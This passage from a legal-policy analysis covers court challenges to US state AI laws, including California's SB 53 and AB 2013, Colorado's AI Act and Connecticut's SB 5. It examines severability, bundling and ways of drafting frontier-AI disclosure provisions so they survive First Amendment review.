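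California could also win in a way that leaves SB 53 open to challenge. If the Ninth Circuit upholds AB 2013 under *Central Hudson*, as Bernal did, every later disclosure law will have to pass that test on its own evidence. Transformer notes that even intermediate review would give companies a stronger basis to sue. It also reports that Ben Rashkovich of Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology expects the courts to lean toward California. His group filed a brief supporting the state.

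### The climate-disclosure ruling

Nine days before the argument in xAI's case, the Ninth Circuit ruled on two California climate laws that resemble SB 53 more closely than AB 2013 does. Newsom signed both climate laws in October 2023.

SB 253 applies to companies that do business in California and have more than $1 billion in annual revenue. They must report their greenhouse gas emissions, which the law divides into three "scopes":

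- Scope 1 is what the company emits itself, for example from its delivery vans.
- Scope 2 comes from the electricity, heating and cooling it buys.
- Scope 3 is everything else along its supply chain, such as emissions from the factory that built the vans.

SB 261 sets a lower revenue threshold of $500 million and requires companies to report every two years on the financial risks climate change poses to them. The court estimated that SB 253 covers about 1,971 companies and SB 261 about 2,675, according to the Dispute Index's *California SB 253 and SB 261 climate disclosure ruling, Ninth Circuit* (2026).

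The US Chamber of Commerce and other business groups sued in 2024. In August 2025, Judge Otis Wright refused to block either law and applied the *Zauderer* test to SB 253, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *California Wins Key Victory in Ongoing Challenge to Its Climate Disclosure Laws*. The Ninth Circuit suspended SB 261 that November while it considered the appeal. On November 9, 2026, in *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, a divided panel held that Scope 1 and 2 reports could go ahead but that Scope 3 reports and all of SB 261 were likely unconstitutional.

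The majority treated Scope 1 and 2 emissions disclosures as commercial speech. WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) quotes the judges as saying that emissions disclosures "function like product warnings in capital markets," because high emissions can signal lower returns for investors. A company reports figures about its own operations and does not have to accept blame or endorse the state's climate policy. The court applied intermediate scrutiny without deciding whether *Zauderer* was available. It credited studies finding that such mandatory reporting cut emissions by about 7% to 8%.

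The Scope 3 requirement failed because it covers emissions that other parties produce. A company would have to collect data from its suppliers and customers or estimate it from industry averages, and the court doubted that either method would be accurate enough. The court also thought these emissions had too little to do with a company's own finances to count as commercial speech, so it applied strict scrutiny, and California could not show that nothing less burdensome would work.

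SB 261 failed for a different reason. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains that the law would have required companies to predict future legislation, lawsuits and reputational damage, and to say how climate change should affect their business strategy. The majority saw these as value-laden judgments on a politically contested subject, which companies had to express within a framework the state had chosen.

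The ruling is preliminary, and the panel was split, so the full Ninth Circuit or the Supreme Court may take up the case. Judge Wright must also decide whether the Scope 3 rule is severable. If he finds it is not, the reporting requirements the Ninth Circuit just allowed could be struck down with it. A disclosure law can face the bundling problem even when all its rules concern the same subject.

### Is a catastrophic-risk assessment more like an emissions figure or a climate-risk report?

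It has features of both, and it also shares something with Scope 3.

| | Own emissions (allowed) | Scope 3 emissions (blocked) | Climate-risk report (blocked) | SB 53 risk assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct it describes | The company's | Suppliers' and customers' | The company's, and how governments and markets respond to climate change | The company's model, and people who might misuse it |
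| Who has the data | The company | Mostly other firms | For much of it, nobody yet | The company, for its test results |
| Past or future | Past | Past | Largely future | Past tests, future risk |
| Judgment required | Little | Estimates | A great deal | Some, depending on the model |

Suppose a developer tests its new model on a set of difficult virology laboratory questions and finds that it answers 60% correctly, against 40% for human specialists. Those figures describe the company's own product. The developer then has to judge whether the model would give a novice meaningful help in making a biological weapon. That judgment is a prediction about what other people could do with the model, and two competent safety teams could disagree about it after seeing the same scores. SB 53 requires large developers to summarize both the assessment and its results, so the test figures and the prediction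 will usually appear in the same document.

People who see frontier disclosures as product information would point first to test scores. MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026) reported that California told the Ninth Circuit that AB 2013 regulates "classic commercial speech." The state could make much the same argument for SB 53. A bank that plans to build its customer service on a model has an obvious interest in whether the developer can keep the model under control. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) adds that AI companies control most of the information about how their systems work, and that people need this information both as consumers and as citizens.

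That argument's reference to citizens may be a problem for the state, though. Bernal called training-data summaries commercial speech because they help customers choose, but SB 53 exists mainly to protect people who may never use the product. Someone choosing a chatbot to draft emails has little reason to care about its virology capabilities. The link to a sale is weakest for assessments of models that a company uses only internally, since there may be no customer. The summaries of those assessments go only to the state, however, and look more like ordinary regulatory reporting.

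xAI has directed its arguments at AB 2013, so the case against SB 53 takes some extrapolation. A challenger would say that the act makes companies speculate about disasters that have never happened, using the state's definition of a disaster. It would quote the Ninth Circuit's objection that SB 261 makes companies "answer a speculative and contested policy question." It could add that a developer has to discuss catastrophe at the very moment it launches a product, which no company would choose to do.

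That last point is weaker than it sounds, because several leading developers published safety frameworks and risk assessments before any law required them to. The comparison with SB 261 is also imperfect. SB 53 requires companies to assess how their own products might harm the outside world, as engineers already have to do for aircraft and drugs, whereas SB 261 required companies to say how the outside world might harm them and what they should do about it. Developers also hold the evidence themselves, so the accuracy problem that defeated Scope 3 disclosure is less serious here.

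If a court applied strict scrutiny, California would have little trouble showing a compelling interest in preventing mass deaths. Proving that it had no less restrictive option would be harder. In the climate case, the court suggested that California could encourage voluntary disclosure or regulate emissions directly, and a developer could make the same argument about AI safety. That argument is awkward for California because it chose transparency as the lighter option. In 2024, Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm. That duty would have cost companies more, but much of it would have been easier to defend under the First Amendment because it regulated what they do.

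California would also lack the kind of evidence that helped it on Scopes 1 and 2. Researchers could measure emissions before and after companies started reporting them. SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, and researchers can't count any catastrophes it has prevented. The state could offer indirect evidence, such as companies improving their tests once outsiders could read about them, but it would need to collect that evidence.

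A challenge to SB 53 in the Ninth Circuit would therefore probably end in a split decision, as the climate case did. The requirements to disclose basic facts about each model and to report incidents should survive. The framework requirement has a good chance too, because the framework mostly describes a company's existing practices, and the *X Corp.* panel suggested that states may require companies to disclose existing policies. The requirement to publish summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments is the most likely to be struck down, though a judge could still uphold the part that covers test results.

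A challenge to the frontier provisions alone needs a plaintiff, and most large developers have shown little interest in suing. xAI is the obvious exception. It sued Colorado over the state's AI Act in April 2026 while still appealing its loss in California.

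## Does bundling attract lawsuits, and what do they cost?

Bundling probably attracts few lawsuits that would not have been filed anyway. The companies and groups that sue over state AI and internet laws target particular rules, and they have challenged them both in separate acts and in larger ones. Bundling matters more once a suit has started, because a pause in enforcement or a rewrite of the law can affect provisions that nobody challenged.

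### Who sues, and what they want

Trade groups bring most of the suits over children's use of the internet. One of them, NetChoice, opposes requiring its members to check ages, limit feeds or show warning labels. Sugue reports that in its suit against Vermont, NetChoice argues that the state's law would push websites to collect sensitive information from all users, including adults. That argument is unrelated to AI catastrophes, but some of NetChoice's members also train large models, so it could have reason to challenge a frontier provision if they asked.

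Elon Musk's companies sue over a wider range of laws. X Corp. has challenged California's rules on content moderation reports and election deepfakes, and Minnesota's election deepfake law. xAI has challenged California's training-data law, Minnesota's nudification ban and Colorado's AI Act. Musk's companies train frontier models, run a chatbot and own a social network, so nearly every contentious part of an act like Connecticut's SB 5 could apply to them.

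Free-speech organizations mostly want precedents. Alliance Defending Freedom and the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute represent satirists, and FIRE files briefs in other people's cases. These groups are unlikely to challenge a rule that protects whistleblowers at AI companies, because it would not injure a satirist.

The US Justice Department wants fewer state AI laws of any kind. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order calling for a "minimally burdensome" national AI policy. The attorney general then set up an AI Litigation Task Force whose sole job, according to the department's memo creating it, is to challenge state AI laws that conflict with that policy. The department joined xAI's suit against Colorado and also filed in support of xAI's challenge to Minnesota's nudification ban, according to Constantin (2026), in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*.

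### xAI v. Weiser

Colorado passed its AI Act, SB 24-205, in 2024 to stop AI systems from discriminating when they help decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. The act would have required developers and businesses to take reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination," assess the risks regularly and publish disclosures. Although it was neither a frontier law nor a bundled statute, the case is useful here because a frontier developer sued, the federal government joined the developer, and the state replaced the act five weeks after the suit began.

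xAI sued Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, on April 9, 2026, almost three months before the act was due to take effect. Under the First Amendment, it argued that the act compelled speech, discriminated by content and viewpoint, and burdened users' speech rights, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. It also claimed that the act was vague, regulated companies outside Colorado and violated equal protection. The act's definition of discrimination exempted efforts to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination." xAI said this would force developers to promote the state's views on subjects like racial justice, as Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* recounts.

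On April 24, the United States asked to join the case on xAI's side. It argued that companies could avoid liability for unequal results only by adjusting their systems with race and sex in mind. The Justice Department (2026) described this as forcing companies to "infect their products with woke DEI ideology." Colorado did not object, and the judge granted the request the same day.

The judge had little choice, because a federal statute gives the government a right to join equal protection cases that the attorney general certifies as important. The Justice Department could not use that statute to join a challenge to a typical frontier AI provision, since a duty to report safety incidents does not treat people differently by race or sex. It would have to find another legal basis for joining, support the challenger without joining, or bring its own suit.

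Three days later, Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung approved a pause in enforcement that both sides had requested. The order has some unusual terms:

- Weiser may not enforce SB 24-205, or any law that replaces or amends it in the 2026 session, or even open an investigation.
- This covers all violations up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction. Weiser therefore cannot wait for the ruling and then penalize earlier conduct.
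- xAI does not have to file that request until 28 days after the state adopts final rules under whichever law is in force.

Legislators introduced the replacement bill on May 1, four days after Chung signed the order, and sent it to Governor Jared Polis within about a week. Only eight legislators, all Republicans, voted against it at any stage, according to the Miami Herald's *After two years of struggle, lawmakers are poised to rewrite* (2026). Polis signed it on May 14.

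The new law, SB 26-189, is much narrower. The legislature dropped the duty of reasonable care and the risk assessments. A business must tell people when AI will play a significant part in an important decision about them. Someone who is turned down can correct inaccurate data and, in some cases, ask a human to review the decision.

The law's sponsors said repealing the old act would make the lawsuit moot, leaving the court nothing to decide, according to Axios' *Colorado lawmakers introduce new AI rules* (2026). But the order allows xAI to amend its complaint and challenge the replacement, and the case was still open in mid-November. xAI had not yet asked for an injunction.

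The replacement takes effect on January 1, 2027, and the state must adopt its rules before then. The public comment period ran until at least October 26, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. If the state adopted the rules on December 31, xAI would have until January 28 to file, and the court would then need time to decide. Colorado could therefore have a law in effect for months that its attorney general has promised not to enforce, even though no judge has found it unlawful.

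Colorado also passed a separate Chatbot Safety Act in 2026. According to the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Act Proposed Rules* (2026), the legislature put the act in the same part of the consumer protection code as SB 26-189, and the department is writing rules for both together. A chatbot company might argue that the act "amends" SB 24-205, so the pause covers it too. That argument seems weak because the chatbot act creates its own duties, but loose wording in an agreement can raise the question even when the legislature passed the acts separately.

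### Did the suit cause Colorado to change the law?

The suit probably had little effect on what the new law says. A task force appointed by Polis had released draft legislation on March 17, more than three weeks before xAI sued, according to Axios' *Colorado nears deal to amend AI law* (2026). Colorado Newsline's *‘Massive amounts of money’ doomed Colorado’s landmark 2024 AI law, sponsor says* (2026) reported that the bill legislators introduced in May was virtually identical except for one change. That change made the law tougher on companies by reducing the time they have to fix a violation before facing penalties from up to 90 days to 60, and by ending the right to fix violations first in 2030.

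Polis had wanted changes since he signed the original act. Legislators tried twice in 2025 to rewrite it, and one deal collapsed within half a day of its announcement. Senator Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored both the old act and its replacement, blamed how much technology companies were spending on the issue. He also said the new bill reflected the Trump administration's decision to take a different approach to AI regulation.

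The best evidence that the suit did matter is that the new law leaves out the diversity exemption, which the Justice Department had challenged (Bloomberg Law, *Overhaul of Colorado AI Bias Law Headed to Polis for Signature*, 2026). But if Colorado Newsline is right about how little the bill changed, the task force had already dropped the exemption before anyone sued.

The suit may have made the compromise easier to pass. Once Weiser agreed not to enforce the old act, its supporters could no longer threaten to let it take full effect in June if the talks failed. Rodriguez privately tried to restore the risk assessments but gave up for fear of losing the deal. But he attributed the resistance to startups and their investors and did not mention xAI. The federal pressure he described had also begun months earlier, when the executive order singled out Colorado's act for criticism.

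### Have the frontier laws drawn suits?

No suit had been reported by early December 2026 against the main frontier laws, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law on July 6 (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). Nobody appears to have sued over Connecticut's SB 5 either. Spokeo and other people-search companies have sued Connecticut's attorney general, but over a privacy law that lets people delete online profiles about themselves, according to Law360's *Spokeo Says Conn. Privacy Law Targets Protected Speech*.

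No suits have been filed over the three separately enacted frontier laws or the one bundled statute, which is almost no evidence about whether bundling attracts suits. If each separate act had a 30% chance of being challenged by now, and bundling doubled that to 60%, all four acts would go unchallenged about 14% of the time. If bundling made no difference and every act had a 30% chance, that figure would be about 24%. The record fits the second assumption slightly better, but the whole difference comes from the one bundled act, Connecticut's.

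It is also too early to expect most of the suits, because challenges can come shortly before a law takes effect. xAI challenged California's training-data law three days before it took effect, and NetChoice challenged Vermont's law about five weeks before its start date. Connecticut's social media rules do not begin until January 2028, so the lack of a suit against them means very little. The lack of a suit against the companion chatbot rules, which begin on January 1, 2027, is slightly more informative.

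Bundling seems to have made no difference to whether speech rules were challenged, so Connecticut should expect lawsuits too. California's election deepfake acts and the warning label laws in California and New York were enacted by themselves, and all drew suits. Minnesota's warning label requirement, one section of a very large act, was also challenged.

If Connecticut had passed its social media rules as a separate act, NetChoice would have the same reasons to sue over them. Splitting the bill would mainly have prevented a challenger to those rules from also asking the judge to block section 2, the frontier provision. It would not have stopped a company that objects to section 2 itself from suing.

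### What a suit can cost before anyone loses

Even a state that wins on appeal can lose more than a year of enforcement, as California did with the unchallenged rules in its Design Code Act. An appeal can also delay a law that survived in the trial court, as when the Eighth Circuit halted Minnesota's nudification ban.

Agreed pauses are easier to overlook because they don't produce a ruling against the state. Attorneys general have good reasons to accept them, since a pause avoids a rushed hearing and an early decision that might go badly, and gives the legislature time to fix the law. But it also means the plaintiff doesn't have to show that it will probably win. Colorado agreed to a pause that covers both its old act and the replacement.

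The scope of such an agreement matters especially for a bundled statute. If Connecticut's attorney general agreed to pause "SB 5" during a suit over the social media rules, he would suspend the whistleblower protections too, which he could avoid by pausing only section 39. Colorado's order also bans enforcement without naming a particular company, so xAI's competitors seem to benefit from it as well.

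Legal fees are a smaller cost. A plaintiff who wins a constitutional case against a state official can usually recover its lawyers' fees from the state. California paid about $1.3 million to the video game industry after losing *Brown*, the 2011 case on violent games. Fees can rise if the plaintiff successfully challenges more of an act, but the state would owe much the same fees if it lost a case over a speech rule enacted on its own.

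A state that changes a doubtful law early may avoid paying its challengers' legal fees. In *Lackey v. Stinnie* (2025), Virginia drivers had won a preliminary injunction against a law that suspended their licenses over unpaid court debts, and the state then repealed the law. The Supreme Court held that the drivers could not recover fees because they had never won a lasting judgment. If the Colorado case ended as moot, xAI would probably have to pay its own lawyers. But if a legislature reopens a bundled statute to avoid fees over a speech rule, lobbyists also get a chance to weaken the frontier provision.

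Colorado illustrates that danger. It dropped the old act's risk assessments, the part most similar to the assessments that frontier laws require, even though no court had ruled against them. However, legislators can reopen an act without any lawsuit, as New York did when it amended the RAISE Act three months after the governor signed it.

Finally, lawsuits can set bad precedent, but bundling hardly affects that risk. A challenger to SB 53 would cite *X Corp. v. Bonta*, a decision on reports required of social media companies, which concerned a law that did not address frontier AI. Connecticut, New York and Vermont are all under the same federal appeals court, the Second Circuit. If that court ruled on NetChoice's suits against New York and Vermont, its reasoning would bind a judge hearing a case about SB 5 or the RAISE Act, even if Connecticut had split its bill.

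### Standing for each provision

To have standing in federal court, a plaintiff must show that each provision it challenges injures it or is about to. To challenge Connecticut's whistleblower section, for example, NetChoice would have to identify at least one member that the section covers and explain how it harms that member. That would be hard, because a ban on punishing whistleblowers does little to burden a company that had no plans to punish them.

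Justice Samuel Alito proposed a possible way around it in *California v. Texas* (2021). Texas and other states argued that the Affordable Care Act's requirement to buy health insurance was invalid and that courts therefore had to strike down the rest of the act. Congress had already cut the penalty for being uninsured to zero. The Supreme Court ruled 7-2 that the challengers lacked standing, because an unenforceable requirement did not injure them.

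Alito argued in dissent that other parts of the act did cost the states money, so the states could rely on that injury and argue that those parts could not survive without the insurance requirement. The majority declined to consider this theory because the challengers had not raised it earlier in the case.

If a court accepted Alito's theory, an AI developer that runs no companion chatbot could try to escape section 2 by attacking the companion rules. It would argue that section 2 injures it, that the companion rules are unconstitutional, and that section 2 cannot survive without them. The developer would have to prove the last point under Connecticut's severability law, and would probably fail. The theory would therefore increase the number of possible plaintiffs more than it would improve their chances of winning.

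### Relief for the plaintiffs only

*Trump v. CASA* (2025) limits how far an injunction can reach beyond the plaintiffs who win it. Several federal judges had blocked President Trump's birthright citizenship order nationwide. The Supreme Court held 6-3 that federal courts probably lack the power to issue such "universal" injunctions. A court should give complete relief to the plaintiffs before it and generally go no further. The case involved a federal policy, but the reasoning concerns the powers of federal courts, so it also applies when they block state laws.

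Limiting an injunction to the challengers gives most speech rules significant protection. If a judge blocked a warning label for NetChoice's members, the state could still enforce it against every other platform, at least until they sued too. The protection is weaker for a frontier provision because so few companies train the largest models. If eight companies met the revenue threshold and five belonged to a trade group that won an injunction, the state could still enforce the law against the other three, but it couldn't require information from the developers of most of the leading models.

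The decision also leaves other ways to get broad relief. Plaintiffs can bring class actions, in which a few companies sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. State courts follow their own rules on injunctions. A state can also agree to more than a federal judge could order, as Colorado apparently did.

### When the bundle itself is unconstitutional

Most state constitutions limit each bill to one subject. The rule is meant to stop legislators from combining measures that could not pass separately, and to let them vote on one matter at a time. A court can invalidate an act for breaking the rule even if every provision is valid on its own, because the violation is the combination itself.

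The rules in the states with frontier laws or bills differ a great deal.

| State | Single-subject rule | How strictly courts apply it |
|---|---|---|
| Connecticut | None | Does not arise |
| New York | Only for private or local bills | Does not arise for a general law like the RAISE Act |
| California | All statutes | Loosely; the parts need only be reasonably related to each other or to a common purpose |
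| Utah | Nearly all bills | Loosely, with doubts resolved in the legislature's favor |
| Illinois | Nearly all bills | Loosely in principle, but the state's supreme court has voided whole acts |

SB 5 is therefore safe from this challenge, even though it combines teacher training, layoff notices and social media feeds. Utah's HB 286 would probably have passed the test too, since its two safety plans both dealt with harm from AI systems. But even California has limits. In *Harbor v. Deukmejian* (1987), its supreme court decided that "fiscal affairs" was too broad to count as a single subject.

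The danger is greatest in Illinois. In *Johnson v. Edgar* (1997), the state's supreme court considered an act that covered, among other things, community notification about child sex offenders, employers' monitoring of phone calls and a fee on fuel. The state defended the act as a public safety measure. The court found no natural and logical connection between the act's parts and struck down the whole act, including the sex offender provisions, which nobody thought objectionable in themselves.

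A copy of Connecticut's act would be risky there. "Artificial intelligence" does not obviously cover limits on social media notifications, and "online safety" does not cover layoff notices. A severability clause would probably not help, because the defect would be in how the legislature passed the whole act. SB 315 should be much safer if it covers only frontier developers, as the California and New York laws largely do.

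The rule also weakens the protection that standing provides. A company facing a fine under the social media section could argue that the entire act is void, and if it won, the whistleblower section would be void too. It would normally have to argue this in state court, because federal courts generally cannot order state officials to follow state law unless the state consents. Companies that prefer federal court for their First Amendment claims would have to decide whether a second suit in state court was worthwhile.

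### The executive order and child safety

The December 2025 executive order makes an exception for child safety in only one place. It tells the president's advisers to propose a federal law that would override, or preempt, state AI laws, but not "otherwise lawful" state laws on child safety. The exception doesn't cover the Justice Department's task force, which can sue over a child-safety law if it finds a legal ground. The department's support for xAI in Minnesota fits this reading, since the nudification ban protects children as well as adults.

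Other parts of the order bear more directly on frontier provisions. It directed the Commerce Department to identify burdensome state AI laws, including any that might make developers disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. States with laws on that list could lose some federal broadband money. A duty to publish a safety framework is an obvious candidate for the list, more so than a duty to protect whistleblowers.

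Federal policy thus reverses the pattern in the courts, where rules about children and social media have attracted far more challenges than rules about catastrophic risk. A statute that bundles the two can draw both sets of opponents. A federal law would presumably preempt particular kinds of rules and leave judges to decide section by section which parts of each act survive, so child-safety provisions would not shield the rest of an act. The White House opposed Utah's HB 286 despite the bill's child protection plan.

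States have mostly kept legislating. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that they were regulating AI increasingly often six months after the order. Repealing a law has not always satisfied the administration. A federal proposal in July 2026 still singled out Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, two months after the state repealed it, according to *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026).

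## How can a statute be drafted to protect its frontier provisions?

The best protection is to write frontier provisions that don't depend on anything in the speech rules. A severability clause also helps, particularly if it names the provisions that should survive. Comparing two drafts of an invented act shows how much these choices matter.

### Two drafts of one act

Suppose California legislators want an act that requires frontier developers to publish a safety framework, bans election deepfakes, and requires chatbots to remind minors every hour that they are talking to software. The three rules share as much as possible in draft A, much like the rules in California's Age-Appropriate Design Code Act, and almost nothing in draft B.

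| | Draft A | Draft B |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Any business whose AI system can generate content likely to cause serious harm | Frontier part: developers above a computing threshold. Deepfake part: people who distribute election material. Chatbot part: operators whose own data show many users under 18 |
| Risk assessment | One duty to assess "serious harm, including harm to children from what a chatbot tells them" | One duty in the frontier part, on catastrophic risk, and another in the chatbot part, on minors |
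| Safety framework | Explains how the developer will reduce "the risks identified in the assessment" | Covers listed topics, such as security and incident response, and does not mention the assessment |
| Enforcement | One section, with 90 days to cure a violation for businesses that have completed the assessment | Separate penalties in each part |
| Findings | Deepfakes, chatbots and advanced models need "a single response" | Separate findings for each part |
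| Severability clause | None | The frontier part "shall continue in effect" if a court invalidates or blocks any of the other parts |

### If a court strikes the deepfake ban

California courts ask whether the invalid part is grammatically, functionally and volitionally separable. Draft A does fairly well on all three.

A judge can delete the ban without changing the wording of the framework duty. The enforcement section would still mention the deleted ban, but that should not matter. In *Matosantos*, the 2011 redevelopment case, a few sections of the surviving act dealt with agencies that had stopped making payments under the invalid act. The California Supreme Court called those sections "simply irrelevant" and kept the rest of the surviving act.

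A developer can publish a framework whether or not the law bans fake videos of candidates, so the framework duty also works without the ban.

The volitional requirement is harder to meet. A challenger would quote the findings, which call for "a single response," and argue that legislators wanted all of the act or none of it. The state would cite a 1975 California decision, which the Ninth Circuit quoted in 2026. The California court supposed that supporters of a partly invalid law "would be happy to achieve at least some substantial portion" of the law's purpose. The state should win, though a trial judge could disagree and block the whole act until an appeal.

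Draft A's coverage definition is a bigger problem, and severability law cannot solve it. Every rule in the draft, including the framework duty, applies to a business because of the content its system can produce, so a challenger would argue that the entire act is content-based. When NetChoice made that argument against the Design Code Act, it failed because that act could cover a business based on its audience alone. Draft A has no way to cover a business without regard to content. Draft B uses a computing threshold that does not depend on content, and its chatbot part follows Johnson's advice to define businesses by their users.

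In draft B, a judge can remove the whole deepfake part without affecting the frontier part, and the severability clause should settle the volitional question. *Matosantos* is good authority for relying on the clause. The challengers in that case had evidence that legislators saw the two redevelopment acts as a package. The legislature had passed them instead of the governor's proposal to abolish the agencies, and several members had said in debate that they wanted to reform redevelopment, not end it. But one of the acts had a clause under which the other would continue if a court struck down the payment program. The court called that clause "conclusive" because, unlike a generic clause, it dealt with the exact question before the judges.

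### If a court strikes the assessment duty

If a court then strikes draft A's assessment duty because it makes companies give opinions on what chatbots should tell children, the state would ask the judge to keep the duty for catastrophic risks only. Deleting the words about children would not limit the duty to those risks, because "serious harm" would still include harm to children.

The text of the Design Code Act was more divisible, but the Ninth Circuit still blocked its entire assessment duty in 2024 because most of the eight listed factors concerned harmful content. Two of the factors concerned product design and data collection, and the court did not decide whether an assessment limited to those two would be valid.

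Draft A's framework duty would then fail the grammatical requirement, because it requires developers to address risks identified in an assessment that no longer exists. The Ninth Circuit blocked several Design Code provisions for this reason. Goldman (2024), who opposes the law, wrote in *Ninth Circuit Strikes Down Key Part of the CA Age-Appropriate Design Code* that losing everything linked to the assessments gutted key parts of it.

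The framework duty would probably fail the functional requirement too, because a duty to reduce "the risks identified" is vague if nobody has to identify any. Under the test the Ninth Circuit quoted from a California appeals court, the remaining provisions must stand on their own and must not become vague without the invalid ones.

The volitional requirement would matter mainly for the chatbot reminder. Draft A's cure period depends on the assessment, so if the assessment were struck down, the cure period would be too. A challenger would then argue that legislators would not have passed the other rules without the cure period, a question California and NetChoice are still litigating. But the reminder does not mention the assessment and would probably survive, so Draft A could lose its frontier provision and keep a speech rule.

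The state could ask a court to reword the framework duty so that it no longer relies on the assessment. California's courts sometimes do this if the legislature's policy is clear and legislators would have preferred a reworded law to an ineffective one. A federal judge would be more reluctant to rewrite a state law.

In draft B, the frontier part loses nothing if a court strikes the assessment about minors. If the court strikes the assessment about catastrophic risk, developers would no longer have to assess how dangerous their models are. They would still have to describe their security and their plans for incidents, because the framework duty does not refer to the assessment. The severability clause in the table would not help here, since it only protects the frontier part from the loss of other parts. A careful drafter would add a sentence making the duties within the frontier part severable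 from each other.

### Ranking the drafting choices

The table ranks five choices by how much each would protect the frontier provision.

| Choice | What it would change in draft A | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Separate acts | A suit over the speech rules would normally leave the frontier act out of the case | Each bill needs its own majority, and one may fail |
| 2. Separate parts | The framework would no longer depend on a shared definition or assessment | A longer bill, with definitions that can drift apart |
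| 3. Independent enforcement | Losing the cure period would not affect the frontier penalties | Companies face several sets of procedures |
| 4. A specific severability clause | It would show that legislators wanted the frontier part even by itself | Legislators must say which parts they could do without |
| 5. A general severability clause | It would create a presumption in favor of saving the rest | Almost nothing |

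The third and fourth choices, independent enforcement and a specific clause, are close. Independent enforcement ranks higher because it works even in states where judges give less weight to such clauses, and because no clause can supply a missing penalty. But a specific clause might well have ended the dispute over the cure period in California's Design Code. It also takes only one sentence, so of the five choices it probably offers the most protection for the drafting effort.

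Separate acts offer the most protection but are politically the hardest option. Bundling probably helped Connecticut's frontier section become law, and legislators who split a similar bill may pass only the chatbot rule or only the frontier provision.

Legislators can keep a political deal together by passing two acts, each of which takes effect only if the other passes. California already uses this kind of condition in Government Code *Section 53738.10* (2024), a severability clause that operates only if voters approve a particular constitutional amendment. A challenger could cite this link between the acts as proof that legislators wanted both or neither, so each act should provide that it stays in force if a court later strikes down the other.

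To stand independently, each part of a statute needs its own definitions as well as its own heading. According to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), California's frontier act added provisions to three different codes. Stanford Law School's *AI Life Cycle Core Principles Framework Scoring Analysis* (2025), which outlines an earlier version of the bill, shows the whistleblower rules in their own chapter. In the final act, those rules still use definitions from another chapter, which makes them less independent than their placement suggests.

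A vague term shared by several provisions can also make each of them vague, as happened with the five Design Code rules that are still blocked. California argued that a business would break some of these rules only if it knew or had reason to know of the harm. That requirement did not cure the vagueness, because a business still could not tell what counted as harm. EPIC points out that the legislature could remove the vague terms and keep most of the substance, and that newer laws in Vermont, Nebraska and South Carolina do not use them. Frontier provisions are safer with their own definition of catastrophe, preferably one with numerical thresholds, like SB 53's.

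Drafting manuals differ on general severability clauses. Pennsylvania Code's *Severability clause*, part of the state's drafting manual, says such a clause "is not necessary and should not be used," because a general statute already makes every act severable. The same manual provides a standard form for one in Pennsylvania Code's *Severability section*. The advice against using one makes sense for boilerplate, but a clause that names the surviving parts gives a judge information that the general statute does not.

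Section 66540.69 of the California Government Code (2009) declares that the legislature would have passed every chapter, sentence and phrase of the title even if others were invalid. That answers the volitional question, but a judge may doubt that legislators considered each phrase separately. Draft B's clause is more believable because it makes only one claim, about one part of the statute.

The timing of the severability clause can also matter. The Regulatory Review's *Severability in Agency Rulemaking* (2018) describes advice from the Administrative Conference of the United States, which recommends improvements to federal agencies' procedures. The Conference advises agencies that expect a lawsuit to consider early whether parts of a rule can work independently, write the text accordingly, and include the severability clause in the proposed rule so that the public can comment on it. Legislators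 could likewise put the clause in the bill before committee hearings, which would make it harder to dismiss as a last-minute addition.

Capitol Weekly's *Micheli Files* mentions inseverability clauses as an option for California bills, but one covering the whole statute would let a successful challenge to the deepfake ban take down the frontier provisions too. A narrower clause could be useful. Draft B could say that if the deepfake ban falls, its labelling rule for parody falls too, which would avoid the problem with AB 2839's parody label.

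### Fallback clauses

A fallback clause provides a substitute rule that takes effect if a court strikes down the original. Dorf (2015), in *Coercing the Judiciary, Hypothetically and Kansas-Style*, reports finding a fair number of these in federal and state law. He distinguishes them from coercive fallbacks, which are rare and threaten judges with a bad outcome if they rule against the legislature. His example is a 2015 Kansas law that would have cut off funding for the state's courts if they invalidated a reorganization of the judiciary. Dorf thinks the threat was unconstitutional because judges worried about their funding are not impartial.

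A fallback in draft B could require developers to send their test results to the state confidentially if a court blocks the duty to publish summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments. A severability clause can only preserve the provisions that the court leaves in place, while a fallback would replace some of the information the state had lost. It would also take effect without another vote, which matters if the coalition behind the original act has broken up.

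But a fallback can make the original rule harder to defend. Under strict scrutiny, the state must show that no less restrictive option would work, and the fallback is itself a less restrictive option. *Central Hudson* raises a milder version of the same problem. The state would need to explain in its findings what publication achieves that a confidential report does not, such as letting outside researchers check the developer's reasoning. The Ninth Circuit said in 2024 that confidentiality may have made the Design Code's assessments less burdensome but also less useful to the public.

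Drafters also need to choose the fallback's trigger carefully. If the fallback starts only after a final judgment, the state could go without either rule for years while a preliminary injunction is in force. If it starts with the injunction, the act should say what happens if an appeals court lifts the injunction. Otherwise, companies may not know which rule to follow.

For most frontier provisions, a fallback is probably worth including only for the duty a court is most likely to strike down. Adding one to every duty would suggest that the legislature expected to lose in court.

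### Wording a disclosure duty

Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask for facts rather than judgments, connect disclosures to a product where possible, and avoid making companies adopt the government's framing of a contested issue.

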